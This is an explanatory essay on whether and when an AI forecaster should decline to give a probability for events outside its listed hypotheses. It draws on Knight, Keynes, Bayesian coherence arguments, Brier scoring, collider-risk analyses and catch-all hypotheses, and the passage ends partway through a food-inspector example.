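# When an AI should decline to give a probability for an event outside its model

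## What it means for an event to fall outside a model

Forecasters usually express uncertainty by spreading probability over a list of things that might happen. Weather services and insurers do this, and people now ask large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text) to do it for elections, sports and business. The method doesn't cover events missing from the list, and economists and philosophers have disagreed for about a century over what a forecaster should say when one occurs. Some think a forecaster should give a number regardless, while others think an honest forecaster sometimes has no number to give.

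Suppose a company sells only one product, a plug-in meter that shows households which of their appliances use the most electricity. An investor asks a language model which of three causes will end the product: a cheaper rival, a safety recall, or the loss of the only supplier of its chip. The model answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Four years later, none of the three has happened, but the electricity companies switch to flat monthly fees. Households stop caring how much electricity each appliance uses, and the product fails.

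The three causes make up the model's hypothesis space, the set of possibilities over which it spreads its probability. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) sets out the standard theory, in which the whole space must have probability 1. So a model that takes the three causes as the only options must divide all its probability among them, however bad the list is. The switch to flat fees is an off-model event because no hypothesis in the space describes it or gives it a usable probability. An obvious repair is to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that all those listed so far are false.

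Real tests of AI forecasting look a lot like the investor's question. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on the future. Its prompt template has slots for three outcomes, forbids the model to add more, and accepts only probabilities and a short rationale. The questions in the study were yes-or-no, though, so the two answers covered every possibility. Whether an event falls outside the model can depend on how the question is worded. In the world of flat fees, the correct answer to "Will a rival end the meter?" is no, but "Which of these three will end it?" has no correct answer.

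### Four situations that look alike

The model assigned a probability of 0.1 to losing the chip supplier. If the supplier had gone bankrupt, the investor might have been just as surprised as by the flat fees, but the model had covered that event. Events with a probability of 0.1 should happen about one time in ten, so a single bankruptcy would be very weak evidence against the forecast. Flat fees were outside the model because it assigned them no probability, not even a low one.

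Suppose the form had a line for "something else" and the model had put 0.2 there. Flat fees would then fall under that line, but only in the way that everything unlisted does. The post *the other option* gives an example of how badly people fill this line in. Its author listed five basketball players who might lead the NBA in points per game and gave 23% to "Other". Neither the top scorer, Ja Morant, nor the runner-up was among the five. The author concluded that 60 to 70% would have been better, for a reason available beforehand. The league has 30 teams, so even counting only the best player on each, a list of five leaves out 83% of the options.

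Counting can give a probability for "any other player" when the other players are known, but not for "something else" when nobody has listed what that includes. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) faces the second problem. The model weighs the evidence that AI systems are conscious by averaging over a list of rival views about consciousness, and the list is admittedly incomplete. The paper considers reserving some probability for an "Unknown Theory X", but it is unclear what probability such a theory should get or what it would predict about any particular system. A catch-all can therefore cover an event and still be of little use, because assigning 0.2 to everything unlisted doesn't give a probability for any particular unlisted event.

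An event can also fall outside a model because nobody has thought of it. This is called unawareness, and it differs from ordinary uncertainty. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) describes someone who is uncertain about an event as able to conceive of it without knowing whether it obtains, whereas someone who is unaware has not conceived of it. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision immediately, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By that test, unawareness includes absent-mindedness as well as gaps in the science of the day. For example, when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, with imported coal as a possible alternative, the country's contribution to climate change played no part in the decision.

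Overlooking flat fees is closer to absent-mindedness. Phone companies have charged them for years, and the investor might well have thought of them on a second pass through the list. A second pass would have helped Iceland's planners much less. Both cases are awkward because, as Steele and Stefánsson point out, people can be unaware of their own unawareness, and someone in that state sees no reason to add a line for "something else".

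Vague wording causes a different problem. Suppose flat fees halve the meter's sales, a cheaper rival takes most of what remains, and the company goes on selling forty meters a year to hotels. Did the product end? If so, which cause ended it? More information about the world will not answer these questions until somebody decides what "end" and "cause" mean. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues, 2026) argues that probability theory presupposes well-defined propositions. The theory quantifies uncertainty about facts but cannot express imprecision in the concepts that describe them. The paper turns to fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be true to a degree. A forecaster can more simply ask the investor what the question means. Until the investor answers, there is no definite event to place inside or outside the model.

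### What an AI could reply

An AI that gets the investor's question has more options than a numbers-only form allows.

- It can give numbers for the three causes, as asked. The investor gets something usable, on the assumption that the list is complete.
- It can add "something else" and put a number on that too: say 0.35 for the rival, 0.2 for the recall, 0.05 for the chip and 0.4 for everything unlisted.
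- It can give a range, for example between 0.2 and 0.6 for the rival.
- It can decline, which means giving no number for the event as posed and saying why. The reason might be that the three causes do not cover the ways such a product can end, and that there is no group of similar products from which to estimate the rest.
- It can rewrite the question into one it can answer. "Will the company still be selling the meter in four years?" needs no list of causes, and records of how long household gadgets stay on sale bear on it directly.

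With the rewritten question, flat fees count towards the right answer even though nobody thought of them. But it is a different question, and an investor who wanted to know which danger to insure against may not find it useful. An AI can decline the question about causes and still answer the one about survival.

Declining to forecast depends on the evidence, so if the investor supplied a decent record of how similar meters left the market, the reason for declining would go away. This is easy to confuse with a safety refusal, which depends on what someone might do with the answer. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to answer correctly, and better evidence about the chemistry would not change its refusal.

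Hedging is harder to distinguish from declining, because a hedge also leaves the investor without a number. "Many factors could affect the product's future" is true of every product and commits the speaker to nothing. Declining, done properly, includes a claim that somebody can check and that might be false, such as that the list has gaps or that there are no comparable cases. The philosopher Isaac Levi made much the same distinction in 1985, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*. He wrote that refusing to make a determinate probability judgement may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that a number would be unwarranted and arbitrary on the available evidence, rather than from being unclear about one's own beliefs.

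### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. An event either happens or doesn't, so a single forecast can't show whether a credence of 0.8 was good. People therefore judge forecasters over many events.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 0.8 on a hundred occasions and the event follows on about eighty of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 0.3 every morning has perfect calibration but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

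The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

The score is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its true credence. Suppose its credence is 0.8. Reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 1 gives a worse expected score of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and reporting 0.6 also gives 0.20.

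In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to language models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that draws live questions from prediction markets. Over 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.184, about level with the 0.187 for the market's own prices, and it was better calibrated than the market. That is a respectable record, but someone had already written down the possible outcomes for these questions, and three quarters of them were about sports. The record is therefore not much of a guide to how GPT-5 would do with the meter.

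Prophet Arena splits each question into yes-or-no propositions and averages the squared errors, so lower scores are better. If none of the three causes comes true, the forecast of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 scores (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.15. If the safety recall, which was given 0.3, had ended the product, the same forecast would have scored about 0.29. Oddly, the model scores better when every cause it listed is wrong than when its second choice is right. A model that put 0.1 on each cause would have scored 0.01 when none came true, even if it had no idea what else might happen. The Brier score can therefore reward leaving some probability for unlisted causes, but it can't score a model that declines to give numbers.

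### Knight and Keynes

The argument over missing probabilities goes back to two economists who both published in 1921. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, proposed reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. With risk, people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances, either by calculation or from statistics. An insurer, for example, can estimate fairly well how many houses will burn down this year without knowing which ones. With uncertainty, there is generally no such group because the situation is nearly unique. The investor's question looks like a case of uncertainty. One could group the meter with other gadgets, but it is far from clear which gadgets to include, or whether their histories are relevant to electricity tariffs.

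Knight also conceded a point to the other side. He held that when only a single case is at stake, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. People express their estimate as so many successes in so many trials and feel about it as they would about any other probability. In a list of what goes into uncertainty, Knight added, "for completeness", occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. This is roughly where off-model events enter the literature, although some, such as flat electricity fees, are not revolutionary.

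John Maynard Keynes took a probability to be something like a logical relation between propositions. His *Treatise on Probability* (1921), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, argued that many such relations have no numerical value. Sometimes we can say that one thing is likelier than another but not by how much, and for some pairs we cannot say even that. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), Keynes gave as examples the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention, and wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had made a proper calculation. A language model is in much the same position when a prompt accepts only a number as an answer.

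All of those examples were imaginable. Everyone in 1937 could conceive of a European war. Having no basis for a number and never having thought of the event are separate reasons for declining to give a probability, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the other.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) applies Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty to language models. Bogdan wrote 79 questions meant to involve unmeasurable uncertainty, including one-off forecasts, and gave a selection to seven models with instructions to reason at different lengths. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on these questions by about 17 percentage points (95% credible interval roughly 8 to 26) but did not lower it on control questions with definite answers. The effect was weaker in the two frontier models and absent or reversed in the two weakest. This is some evidence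 that Knight's distinction matches a real difference in how models behave, but the experiment cannot settle whether questions of the unmeasurable kind have probabilities.

The dispute has produced four positions. Some people would always give a number, because they think anyone who has to act is betting on something, and a stated credence at least lets others check the bet. Others would also give numbers but reserve some probability for causes that nobody has listed. A third group reports a lower and an upper probability where the evidence is thin, and asks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, why a credence about the climate in 2080 should be 0.75 and not 0.75001. Planners who work under deep uncertainty, where those deciding do not know or cannot agree on the model or the probabilities, prefer to write several scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how the future might unfold,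 without assigning them probabilities.

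## The case for always giving a number

People who would always give a number treat a probability as a report on the forecaster's state of knowledge. They think a forecaster can weigh what it knows and reach a credence of 0.2 that some unlisted cause will make the meter fail, even without a record of failed meters. In their view, a forecaster who knows very little should treat its number as tentative and revise it quickly, but ignorance is never a reason to have no number. They usually call themselves Bayesians, after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem describes how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives.

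Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends this view in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He answers the objection that probability applies only to things like balls in an urn, where anyone can draw a hundred and count, while a 45% chance of people landing on Mars before 2050 seems to come from nowhere.

### Alexander's arguments

Percentages are a convenient way to express degrees of likelihood. Suppose the head of an expert team reports that a Mars landing by 2050 is "very unlikely". Reaching Pluto by then is also very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would require overturning known physics. She could invent a phrase for each degree of unlikelihood, or she could say 5%. A percentage scale gives her the equivalent of a hundred words, and a space agency may want to act differently at 5% than at 25%. Alexander replies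 to the worry about false precision that people who use percentages are often well calibrated, and that the last digit carries information when the best forecasters say 23%.

This seems right for anyone willing to say "unlikely", who has little reason to refuse a number. But an AI that declines the investor's question isn't saying "unlikely", and no percentage would express its reasons for declining.

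A probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask. This answers a second complaint, that giving a number on a poorly understood subject means claiming knowledge one lacks. Alexander asks for the probability of heads on a fair coin, on a coin biased in an unknown direction, and on a process that may not be a coin, whose outcomes somebody has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without revealing which is which. The answer is 50% each time, although we know far more about the fair coin than about the last process. Ordinary answers don't show the amount of evidence either. "No" is the right answer to whether vaccines cause autism, which scientists have studied at length, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied.

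The mystery process gets 50% because the hidden labels make its two sides interchangeable. Off-model events rarely have this symmetry. An investor who knows nothing about other causes might put 1/2 on "something else", since either a listed cause ends the meter or an unlisted one does, or 1/4, since it is one of four lines. The investor has no reason to prefer either figure. The advice to ask also assumes a conversation, and someone who reads a number copied into a spreadsheet isn't having one.

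Alexander's argument that these numbers are useful is harder to answer. Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, might tell a client that Joe Biden has a 17% chance of being impeached. That number rises when impeachment becomes more likely, and it is close to what markets and other good forecasters reach independently. An oil trader who relied on such numbers would do better over time than one who picked numbers at random. If critics insist that 17% still isn't really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability", provided everyone keeps treating it exactly like a probability. The dispute is then about what the numbers are useful for, which people can investigate.

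Some critics also accuse people of using probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. Alexander answers that a probability is the result of reasoning, whether the reasoning took hundreds of hours or a few seconds. Quoting an expert's 20% is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming, because both refer the listener to arguments written down elsewhere. A language model's arguments are in the rationale it prints beside its forecast, so a number without a rationale refers the reader to very little.

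A final objection is that some subjects are too poorly understood for anyone to give a number. People understand roughly how rockets and Congress work, but hardly anyone knows how AI will develop. Alexander grants that probabilities about AI are more lightly held, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. Somebody with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world ought to say 50%. Most people recoil from that answer, which shows that they know something relevant. For instance, they know that most technologies have not destroyed the world, though AI seems more likely to do so than a mundane invention.

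The investor could reason about flat fees in the same way. Tariffs change now and then and phone companies have already adopted flat fees, but electricity companies are slow to change, so the probability is perhaps 3%. Someone would have to ask about flat fees first, though, and a policy of answering every question with a number doesn't make that happen. Flat fees were outside the model because nobody had named them, whereas Alexander's events all have names.

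### Acting as betting

The coherence argument starts from the fact that people have to act even when they decline to state a credence. Suppose an insurer offers to pay the investor $1,000 if an unlisted cause ends the meter, for a premium of $100. A risk-neutral investor who buys the policy is acting as if the chance were at least 0.1, and one who turns it down is acting as if it were at most 0.1.

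Liron Shapira, a podcaster who defends the Bayesian view, pressed this point on two critics, Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, in the debate *Is P(Doom) Meaningful* (2024). He offered $1,000 against their $10 on whichever candidate they liked in that year's US presidential election. Chugg said he would take the bet. He also accepted that he would stop wanting it if the $1,000 shrank far enough, and that Shapira could do arithmetic on that point and call the result an expected value. But he denied that this was the same sort of quantity as a statistician gets from a data set.

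If actions reveal credences, then those credences need to be consistent with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example. Someone with a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its denial will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells them both bets collects $1.02 and pays out $1, so the buyer loses two cents whether the statement is true or false. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The entry defines a betting quotient as the amount lost if the bet fails divided by the total stake. The general theorem is that if a person's betting quotients break the rules of probability, somebody can make a Dutch book against them.

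The investor's AI could easily fall into this. On Monday it gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three causes. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, the investor asks about "something else" and it gives 0.2. Suppose the meter is certain to end eventually, from exactly one cause. If the AI bets on all four possibilities at its own prices, and a winning bet returns $1, it pays 60 + 30 + 10 + 20 cents, or $1.20, and gets back $1.

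The argument shows that the AI's probabilities must change, but not how. The AI could lower its probabilities for the three listed causes or drop the 0.2, and either change would prevent a guaranteed loss to the bookmaker. Any four probabilities that add up to 1 would also prevent it, including absurd ones.

It also assumes that the bettor will buy or sell each bet at the same price. Someone who would pay no more than 10 cents for the bet on "something else", and would sell it for no less than 50, can often avoid the sure loss. In real decisions, people seldom have to name one price for both buying and selling. Buying the insurer's policy shows only that the investor's credence is not below 0.1. So the need to act does commit people to something numerical, but often to a bound rather than a single figure.

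### Allowing for a mistaken argument

A forecaster who always gives a number also needs one for the possibility that its own reasoning is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to include it. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Let X be "the catastrophe occurs" and A be "the argument is sound". The physicists have calculated P(X|A), the probability of X given that A is true, because no argument can fully allow for its own failure. Everyone else wants to know P(X). The catastrophe must happen either with the argument sound or with it unsound, so the probabilities of those two routes add up to the total:

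P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not-A) P(not-A)

Retractions and errors in published papers give some evidence about P(not-A), the chance that an argument is flawed. One analysis of a large biomedical database found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got the scrutiny that top journals get. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound because many serious errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

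To make the estimate easier, they split soundness into an adequate theory (T), an adequate model built from that theory (M) and correct calculations (C). This gives P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C), if calculation errors are independent of the theory and the model. History has examples of each kind of failure. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they left lithium-7's contribution out of their model. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he didn't account for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. His error is a case of unawareness, and checking his calculations would not have exposed it.

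Now put numbers in. The argument gives one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The total depends on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is flawed:

| P(X\|not-A) | P(X) |
|---|---|
| 0 | just under 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a thousand | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Ord and colleagues use the middle row as their illustration, which gives a risk a thousand times higher than the physicists' figure. But the risks in the table range from about one in a billion to one in a thousand, depending only on the probability assumed for disaster if the argument is wrong. Retraction rates don't help estimate that probability, because they only show how often arguments fail. Estimating it would require knowing what might happen if the theory, model or calculations were wrong in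 a way nobody has identified. Ord and colleagues concede that people "have very little idea" what value to use.

The formula puts the off-model event into P(X|not-A), where its probability is as hard to estimate as before. The formula is still useful, because anyone who still claims "one in a billion" must now defend a tiny value for P(X|not-A) and can't just point to the care that went into the original calculation.

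Ord and colleagues argue that when P(X|A) is extremely low, extra uncertainty is more likely to raise the estimated risk than lower it, because practically any other value is higher. For moderate probabilities, they say, the correction hardly matters and might turn 10% into 10.001%. That is true when flaws are rare, but the lists behind everyday forecasts are often bad. Suppose the AI gives the cheaper rival a probability of 0.6 on the assumption that its list is complete, and there is a 0.4 chance that the list isn't. The rival's total probability is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, plus 0.4 times an unknown between 0 and 1, so it could be anything from 0.36 to 0.76.

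### The collider case

Ord and colleagues applied the method to particle colliders. Critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. There had been a similar fear that an older American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Physicists had put that risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

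The older machine's safety case turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find their own planet intact, even in a universe where most planets are destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so this flaw did not make the experiment dangerous. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to set P(X|not-A) very high.

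Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a layered safety argument for the new collider. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay at once. If that is wrong, only a black hole that could quickly shed its electric charge could be dangerous when made by the collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays. Current physics suggests that a black hole that doesn't decay couldn't do this. If that is wrong too, such black holes would have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars, so the long lives of these stars limit how fast one could consume the Earth. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but they gave no probability.

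Ord and colleagues asked how small the unknown term, the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable, instead of estimating the risk. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, a figure used only for illustration, the overall probability of disaster must be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one in ten thousand arguments this good has a serious error, the unknown term must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

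*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar argument about the same collider. Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The paper contrasts this with a chance of something like one in ten or one in a hundred that the safety assessment contains an error, and argues that this chance mostly determines the ceiling on the risk. But a ceiling corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where every flaw is fatal. The same reasoning would put a ceiling of one in a hundred on many harmless experiments, so a court would need more than a ceiling before stopping an experiment.

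### Yudkowsky's limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality whom many Bayesians take as an authority, disliked the collider numbers. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), he argues that the laws of probability govern all reasoning under uncertainty, whether or not anyone can do the calculations, but that this doesn't mean people should do them. A person trying to catch a ball is better off trusting the brain's built-in machinery than assigning a probability to each landing spot. His rule is that "Numbers should come from numbers," because turning a vague feeling into "one in a thousand" doesn't mean that such events will happen one time in a thousand.

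A speaker at a conference on catastrophic risks put the chance of an error in the collider's safety paper at 1 in 1,000 or more, and the chance of disaster given an error at 1 in 1,000 or more. Yudkowsky would have accepted the argument in words, but thought the figures made shaky reasoning look authoritative. He preferred to debate the general rule of banning experiments whose safety nobody can prove with certainty, because that would bring more consequences and historical cases to mind. He also complained that no physics paper could ever remove this kind of doubt. Ord and colleagues agree, but say that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, since both arguments would have to fail. They seem right, but their reply only addresses the chance of an error, and the estimate for the chance of disaster given an error has less support.

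Yudkowsky admitted that his position was inconsistent. He would fear a lottery machine with a one in a million chance of destroying the world more than he feared the collider. Yet he didn't think he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He left the inconsistency unresolved because he thought accuracy mattered more than consistency.

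His advice to leave uncertainty unspoken rests on the fact that people handle some uncertainty better without words. Something similar may be true of a language model, whose internal processing could carry more information than the figure it gives. But while a fielder can catch the ball without saying anything, the investor who asks a model for advice can't use a judgement that stays inside it. The advice therefore suits an AI that acts by itself, such as one trading the investor's shares, better than one that answers questions.

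Yudkowsky also assumed that numbers people make up will be badly calibrated. GPT-5's record on Prophet Arena makes that look doubtful for recent models, at least on questions with listed outcomes. But Bogdan found that longer reasoning made models less accurate on questions of unmeasurable uncertainty, the kind of harm Yudkowsky expected from deliberation. One could test this directly by asking a model for probabilities in one set of runs and, in another, having it choose between bets on the same events without mentioning probabilities. If the choices did better, his advice would apply to models. Because a model can type "0.03" for flat fees as easily as "0.5" for a coin, the warning about false authority applies whatever the test shows.

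### Whether such credences measure anything

Masrani and Chugg, who draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, have a more basic objection. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Masrani (2020) accepts only probabilities based on a data set. He borrows Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Masrani thinks this rules out probabilistic predictions too, because they would need a distribution over events that nobody yet knows about. He allows only conditional predictions, of the form "if Y happens, X will happen".

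In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*, Chugg imagined one person putting the chance of nuclear war at 1 in 10 and another putting it at 1 in 50. They would ask each other why and end up arguing about weapons and incentives. Chugg would skip the numbers and go straight to that argument. Masrani doesn't mind people rating the strength of their beliefs on a ten-point scale, but he objects when they call the rating a probability and compare it with a figure for volcanoes, which geologists can get by counting eruptions. That complaint about presentation is fair, and a forecaster could meet much of it by saying where each number came from. But an investor can't use a bare rating to decide whether a $100 premium is worth paying.

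Bayesians reply that the Popperian argument would also rule out reasonable forecasts. In a comment quoted in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Max Daniel said it would forbid a probability distribution over how many guests will come to tomorrow's Christmas party. The guests may also learn something overnight that nobody can predict today. People can often judge how likely an event is without foreseeing the knowledge that brings it about. A cheaper rival to the meter might depend on an invention that nobody has made yet, but the investor can still ask how often cheaper rivals replace household gadgets.

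Forecasters also don't always need past cases to give a number. A commenter on the post *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* imagined aliens who see a moon-sized meteor approaching their planet. No meteor has ever hit it, but the aliens know enough physics to forecast their extinction. The post's author agreed, but thought problems start when people dispute the mechanism itself, because the same evidence may then fit every rival account equally well.

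Credences about the future can correlate with what happens, which answers Masrani's question of what they could correlate with if the future has no objective probabilities. Someone can collect all the events to which a forecaster gave 17%, however different, and count how many occurred. Masrani replied in the debate that such records are good only over short horizons, which shifts the dispute from what credences mean to the evidence for them.

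*The Credence Assumption*, a later essay by Masrani, attacks the coherence argument. He traces the supposed laws of rational belief to Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from three premises, including that an agent's belief in any statement is a single real number. No law of nature requires this premise, he says, and without it the Dutch books disappear. The premise is optional, but the Dutch-book argument depends on people's willingness to bet, not on Cox's theorem. The investor has to take or refuse the insurer's policy whether or not anyone accepts the premise.

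The objection is strongest where Masrani speaks of events that nobody yet knows about. In the debate he asked where a Bayesian's hypotheses come from before probabilities are assigned to them. Shapira appealed to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that starts with every hypothesis a computer program could express and reweights them all as evidence comes in. A reasoner using this method would never need to add a hypothesis, but it would need infinite computing power, and Shapira claimed only to approximate it. Chugg replied that the difficulty lies in the approximation. Real reasoners have new ideas, and each one changes the set of possibilities, so all the old probabilities need reworking. The investor's AI would have to do this when it first thought of flat fees. Its probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 already add up to 1, and the rules of probability don't determine how much to subtract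 from each to make room for the new possibility.

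## The case for keeping some probability for the unlisted

A forecaster who expects to have new ideas can reserve some probability for them in advance. If the investor's AI had reserved 0.2 for unlisted causes, it could have assigned part of that to flat fees without changing its probabilities for the three listed causes.

In 1970, the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony suggested that scientists working on a problem spread their credence over the seriously proposed hypotheses, of which there are usually a few, and a catch-all for everything nobody has proposed. Without a catch-all, every unlisted explanation has a probability of 0. Bayes' theorem gets a new probability by multiplying the old one, so an explanation that starts at 0 stays there however well it fits the evidence.

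Some later writers treat the catch-all as a reserve of definite size. John Earman, another philosopher of science, described it in 1992 as a store of probability for theories not yet proposed. Shimony was more cautious and advised against giving the catch-all any number, according to *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015). Giving it a number causes problems when evidence arrives.

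### What evidence does to a catch-all

To update the probability of a catch-all, a forecaster needs its prior and its likelihood. The prior is the probability, before the evidence comes in, that the truth is unlisted. The likelihood, written P(E|catch-all), is the probability of the evidence E if the truth is unlisted.

The prior is easier to state, because a forecaster can ask how often similar lists have turned out to be incomplete, but it still isn't easy. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, points out that a very low prior leaves too little probability for a good explanation that somebody thinks of later, while a very high one makes it hard to prove anything.

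The likelihood is even harder to estimate. A cheaper rival implies something about where and when sales will fall, but "something else" implies nothing until somebody specifies it. P(E|catch-all) is the average probability of E under the unlisted hypotheses, weighted by how probable each would be if none of the listed ones were true. Nobody can work out an average over hypotheses they haven't thought of. In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called the question "utterly intractable" because answering it would mean predicting the future history of science.

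Suppose the meter's sales halve, but only in towns supplied by one electricity company. The AI considers two explanations, a cheaper rival at 0.6 and rumours of a safety recall at 0.3, and puts the remaining 0.1 on the catch-all. The regional pattern would be strange under either listed explanation, so the AI gives it a likelihood of 0.01 under the rival and 0.02 under the rumours. Bayes' theorem says to multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide by the total:

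| Explanation | Prior × likelihood | Result if P(E\|catch-all) = 0.5 | Result if P(E\|catch-all) = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper rival | 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 | 10% | 50% |
| Recall rumours | 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 | 10% | 50% |
| Catch-all | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 | 81% | under 1% |

Either value could be reasonable. If the unlisted causes are mostly like a new tariff at one electricity company, we would expect a regional fall in sales. If they are mostly like a bad website, which would hurt sales everywhere, a regional fall would be very surprising. The AI would have to know roughly what the unlisted causes are to choose between the two values.

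The rival and the rumours are equally likely in both columns. The catch-all changes only the total by which both figures are divided, so it can't change their ratio. The AI can therefore tell the investor that the rumours started out half as likely as the rival and are now equally likely. It can't say whether each has a probability of 10% or 50%, which an investor deciding whether to pay a lawyer to fight the rumours would probably want to know.

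Forecasters can sometimes ignore this problem, because a small catch-all matters much less when a listed explanation fits the evidence well. No likelihood can exceed 1, so the catch-all's probability in the example can't rise above 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.012), or about 89%. If the listed explanations had likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the limit would be about 19%.

*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows how badly a calculation can go wrong when no theory on the list makes the evidence likely. Its example is an urn of 10¹⁵ balls, with 26 theories about how somebody filled it. The favourite, with a prior of about a half, is that every ball is labelled A except one, which is labelled Z. The next 24 theories are the same, but with one of the letters B to Y in place of A. The last theory, with a prior of about 15 in a billion, is that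 every ball is labelled Z.

Somebody then draws a Z. A forecaster who had dropped the last theory as too improbable would still give the favourite a probability of about a half, since the surviving theories all made a Z equally unlikely. With the last theory included, the favourite falls below one in a million. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one can safely ignore very implausible or unknown theories only if one is certain that no unknown theory explains the evidence, or has a known theory that makes the evidence reasonably likely. An AI can check the second condition by looking at the likelihoods its known theories give the evidence. Likelihoods of 0.01 and 0.02 should have made it suspect that its list was incomplete.

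### Splitting the catch-all

Suppose the AI does get suspicious and thinks of a new hypothesis, flat fees. Bayes' rule only covers new evidence about existing hypotheses, so Wenmackers and Romeijn add a second rule for new ones, in a theory they call open-minded Bayesianism.

Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. But five positives are very unlikely even for a careless kitchen, so she begins to wonder whether her test strips are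 contaminated, which would make five positives certain.

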